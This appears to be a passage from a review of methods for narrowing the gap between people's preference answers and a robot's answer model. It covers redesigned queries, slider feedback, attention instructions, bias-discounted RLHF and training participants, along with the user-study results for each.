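Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between people's answers and the robot's model of those answers by changing the question, the model or the person. The table summarises the main tests.

| Remedy | Participants | Learned reward | Experience of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in redesigned scenes | 25 | Closer to the assigned goal | Easier and less demanding |
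| Rankings of three motions that improve over time | 14 | Not measured with people | Ranked best of three algorithms |
| A slider instead of a choice | 18 and 14 | Better predictions, but no better-liked motions | Slightly harder |
| Telling people which feature to watch | 12 | Closer to the assigned goal | Easier, but no clear overall preference |
| A lower β for answers that look biased | None | Tested only on language models | Not tested |
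| Training people to follow the robot's answer rule | 10 per group | Better for one rule, worse for another | One rule was tiring to apply in a new game |

### Changing the question

*CRED* designs the scene as well as the motions. It draws several rewards from those that remain possible, plans the best trajectory for each, and keeps the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It repeats this in many imagined scenes and asks about the most informative one. For an arm carrying coffee across a table, it might move a laptop into the direct path, so that avoiding the laptop requires a longer path. Each option is the best plan for some possible user, so people don't have to compare two senseless motions.

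The 25 participants answered queries from this algorithm and from two others. One chose among random motions in random scenes, and the other tried variations on the motion that was best under its current estimate. The researchers told participants to keep the arm away from electronics and, in a second task, to keep a delivery robot off asphalt. They scored each algorithm by the correlation between learned and assigned rewards over many possible trajectories.

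With six queries per task, the new algorithm achieved a median correlation of 0.97 for the arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot. The medians were 0.75 and 0.57 with random motions, and 0.51 and 0.38 with variations on the current best. The new algorithm's advantage was significant in every comparison except the one with random motions on the arm. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the new algorithm and found its queries the easiest, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other two methods.

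The random motions had done much better with simulated users than with real ones, keeping up with the new algorithm on the delivery task. These motions did not have to reach the goal, which made the queries harder for people to interpret but did not affect simulated users, which only compare rewards. This may not be the whole explanation, because the simulated users also answered more queries.

The correlations measure how well each algorithm recovered weights that participants never saw. The researchers translated the instruction "avoid electronics" into a weight of −2 for passing over electronics and −1 for path length. A participant who followed the instruction but cared less about path length would lower the correlations. The comparison between algorithms is still fair, because the same weights applied to all three.

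Another problem is that people see no progress when an algorithm chooses motions by information gain alone, even when the robot has learned a lot. Such an algorithm selects motions that its current estimate scores equally, and as the estimate improves, these motions become equally mediocre to the user too. CMA-ES-IG, the algorithm that Dennler and colleagues tested on handovers, addresses this problem.

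An older method, CMA-ES, does show progress. It samples motions from a bell-shaped distribution over the features and shifts the distribution towards the motions people rank highly. But most samples fall near the centre, so they look alike. CMA-ES-IG draws many samples from the same distribution, groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each, so the options differ more.

In Dennler and colleagues' experiment, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions, spending five minutes on each task. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (5.50 against 4.87), but not significantly easier than information gain alone (5.13). They also thought the robot adapted to them more with CMA-ES-IG than with either alternative, and ranked it first overall.

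Nobody measured how accurately the robots had learned these people's preferences. In the simulations, information gain alone learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. The tasks with real users had four and six features, so people may have preferred the algorithm that learned their preferences less accurately. The gap in simulation was small, though. With four features, the average match between learned and true weights was 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.93 for information gain, where 1 is perfect.

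### Does a saved favourite help?

People in a pilot wanted to look back at motions from earlier rounds, so Dennler and colleagues added a box that kept one favourite on the screen. They tested all three algorithms with the box, so we can't tell from the experiment what effect it had. It surely helps people keep track of a motion they like, but it is less clear why it would make their rankings more accurate, since ranking three new motions doesn't require remembering an old one. The box could also make the rankings less accurate by anchoring people to their favourite.

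Filling the box in advance would test whether it only helps memory. Suppose the cautious person from the coffee example compares motion C with a new motion that takes seven seconds and tips the cup by six degrees. The new motion is better by 0.6, so they should prefer it 65% of the time. If the box only helps memory, that figure should stay the same whichever motion the box holds. But if they mark each motion down by 0.2 for every second and every degree by which it differs from the favourite in the box, the figure rises to 86% when the box holds A and falls to 35% when it holds B.

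### Asking how much better

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider, which people move further towards a motion the more they prefer it. They modelled the slider's position as proportional to the reward difference, up to the end of the scale, plus normally distributed noise. The robot also learns how large a difference makes each person move the slider all the way, because some people use the extremes more freely than others.

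In two experiments, 18 and 14 people watched videos of a Fetch robot serving drinks. They answered ten queries with a slider and ten by choosing "A", "B" or "about equal". The slider led to significantly better predictions of ten further answers, whether the queries were random or chosen by information gain. However, people did not rate the robot's final motion significantly higher with the slider, and they found it slightly harder to use.

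More accurate weights don't always lead to a better motion. The robot picked its final motion from only 120 trajectories, and the same trajectory will often score highest under two similar sets of weights. In a driving simulation with information gain, the slider improved the match between learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, but the reward of the chosen motion rose only from 97% to 100% of the best possible. The ten further answers were also slider positions, so the predictions may have improved partly because the robot had learned how far each person tends to move a slider.

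People's slider positions were noisy. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in their main simulation. With that much noise, someone whose preference calls for moving the slider a tenth of the way to one side will put it on the wrong side about a third of the time. Wilde and colleagues think the high value may mean their answer model is inaccurate, and suggest learning the noise level during the session.

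### Changing the answer model

Asking better questions does not change the robot's model of how people answer. *CRED*, for example, uses the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. Prospect theory replaces the expected reward in that formula, while two proposals from 2026 change β.

Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β in each query. For two handovers that differ in time and tilt,

log odds of choosing A over B = β₁ × w₁ × (difference in time) + β₂ × w₂ × (difference in tilt).

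If β₁ is zero, the person ignores time. The robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about, asks them to focus on that feature, and sets β to zero for all the others. It does not estimate the β values.

The 12 participants answered queries with and without these instructions, and with and without the corrected starting belief. The instructions significantly improved the learned reward, and helped more when combined with the corrected belief. People also found the queries easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. However, their overall rankings of the conditions did not differ significantly. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

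Such doubts could mislead the robot. Suppose it asks the cautious person to compare A and B by tilt alone. If they do, A is better by 4 and they choose it 98% of the time. If they also consider A's four extra seconds, they choose it 88% of the time. The robot assumes they ignored time, so it learns a weight for tilt that is half the true size. The hurried person, who loses 1 in reward per second and 0.1 per degree, would choose A only 5% of the time if they also considered time, and the robot would conclude that each degree of tilt adds 0.3 to the reward.

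Even if people follow the instructions exactly, answers about tilt alone don't reveal how many seconds they would wait for a level cup. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, combining the instructions with the corrected belief improved the learned reward at first, but the reward then got worse as the robot asked more queries. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instructions as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature.

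The robot could instead try to estimate attention from the answers, but as Xing describes, answers alone cannot separate attention from reward. Suppose a person answers as though each second of waiting lowers the reward by 0.5 and each degree of tilt lowers it by 0.2. The person's weight for tilt may be 0.2, or it may be 0.4 and the person notices only half of the tilt. The best handover depends on which explanation is right, because to avoid ten degrees of tilt, the first person would wait up to four seconds and the second up to eight.

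Asking the same queries with and without a reminder about tilt might help. If the apparent weight on tilt doubles with the reminder, the person was probably overlooking tilt before. However, the reminder could also have this effect by suggesting that tilt ought to matter more.

### Discounting answers that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a separate β for each answer. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen reply reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring. The learner then sets

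β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90% chance gets 0.02 and so has almost no effect on the learned reward.

The researchers tested this on language models, using constructed labels instead of new answers from people. Three out of four labels favoured a biased reply over the correct one. On the larger of two datasets, a model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a varying β. No fixed β could have solved the problem, because none can reverse a three-to-one majority.

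The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed β. For the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

Bias would be harder to judge in preferences between robot motions, because these have no correct answer. If someone always chooses the slower handover, a judge might attribute this to an exaggerated fear of spills. The robot would then discount the answers that best show what this person wants. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

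Lowering β also cannot supply information the person never had. If a video hides contact force and the judge recognises this, the robot will avoid learning a wrong weight for force but still won't learn the right one.

### Changing the person

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the robot's model. Using the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' experiment, they tried to get people to judge clips by either partial return or regret. In one group of experiments, they showed people the relevant numbers beside each clip. In another, they taught people to calculate a score, gave them feedback on 12 practice pairs, and then asked them which path had the higher score instead of which they preferred.

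The simplest intervention changed only the question. The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret. The table shows whether each intervention made people's answers fit the intended rule significantly better than a control group's answers did.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
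|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then queries in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then queries in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the numbers is a proof of concept, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward that a real robot is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but calculating regret may have been too tiring for people who were also learning a new game. People taught to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught to calculate partial return, and were less confident in their calculations.

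Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random exits, the researchers asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider how well each clip had turned out, including luck, but the question significantly moved answers towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions and excludes luck.

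When people's answers fit the model better, the robot did not always learn a better reward. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but a robot that assumed partial return drove worse after learning from their answers than after learning from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the reward from partial-return answers. In the new game, training people in regret improved the learned reward but did not significantly improve the fit.

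These results apply to people who understood the game. The researchers discarded the answers of 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, because these people failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in disaster. In the first training experiment, this removed 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

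### Whose preference does the robot learn?

Training may replace a person's own preference with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their reward, not the reward itself. Their experiments could not test whether training changes what people want, because participants played for assigned points.

People's own judgment seems to differ from the designer's rule at times. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a guide for ambiguous pairs. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect.

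Such disagreements are useful to a robot, and training could remove them. Someone who has learned to compare handovers only by time and tilt may stop reporting that one of them feels threatening. Their answers would then fit the model better, but the robot would learn less from them about what the person wants. To check for this, researchers could collect each person's answers before and after training and have the robot learn a motion from each set. Some days later, the person could choose between the two motions without knowing which set each came from.

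### Cheap checks for future studies

A remedy can make people more consistent, more accurate or just happier with the process, and a few additions to an ordinary experiment would help tell these effects apart. Repeated queries measure consistency, as they did for FARPLS. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), people chose suitable actions for a robot, and every participant repeated the same 20 of the 1,800 scenes. Using the same repeats for everyone prevents some people from looking unreliable just because they got harder queries.

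The researchers then gave more weight to the answers of more consistent people. This reduces noise, but it also gives full weight to someone who always overlooks the same danger.

A researcher who already randomizes the order of the options can check for order effects without extra queries, by counting how often people choose the option they saw first. If order has no effect, this should be about half the time. About 75 answers to near-ties like A and C would reveal the lean of 0.5 from the earlier example, even if each query used a different pair. The control group in the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave 473 answers to randomly ordered clips, so those data could already be used for this check.

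Researchers can avoid display effects by using the same display from the first query to the final test. Dennler and colleagues did this by showing every motion on the robot itself. If the queries have to be on a screen, participants could repeat a few of them with the real robot. The best queries to repeat are pairs where one motion is faster and the other is gentler or further away, because a screen that hides force or distance could reverse people's answers.

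Estimating β for each person takes more answers than most of these sessions provide. Even with known reward differences, 20 answers at a difference of 2 would determine a β of 1 only to within about 0.7. With six or ten answers per person, it makes more sense to fit one β to the whole group and then adjust it for each person based on their answers. Researchers can then test whether the individual values predict held-out answers better than the shared one does.
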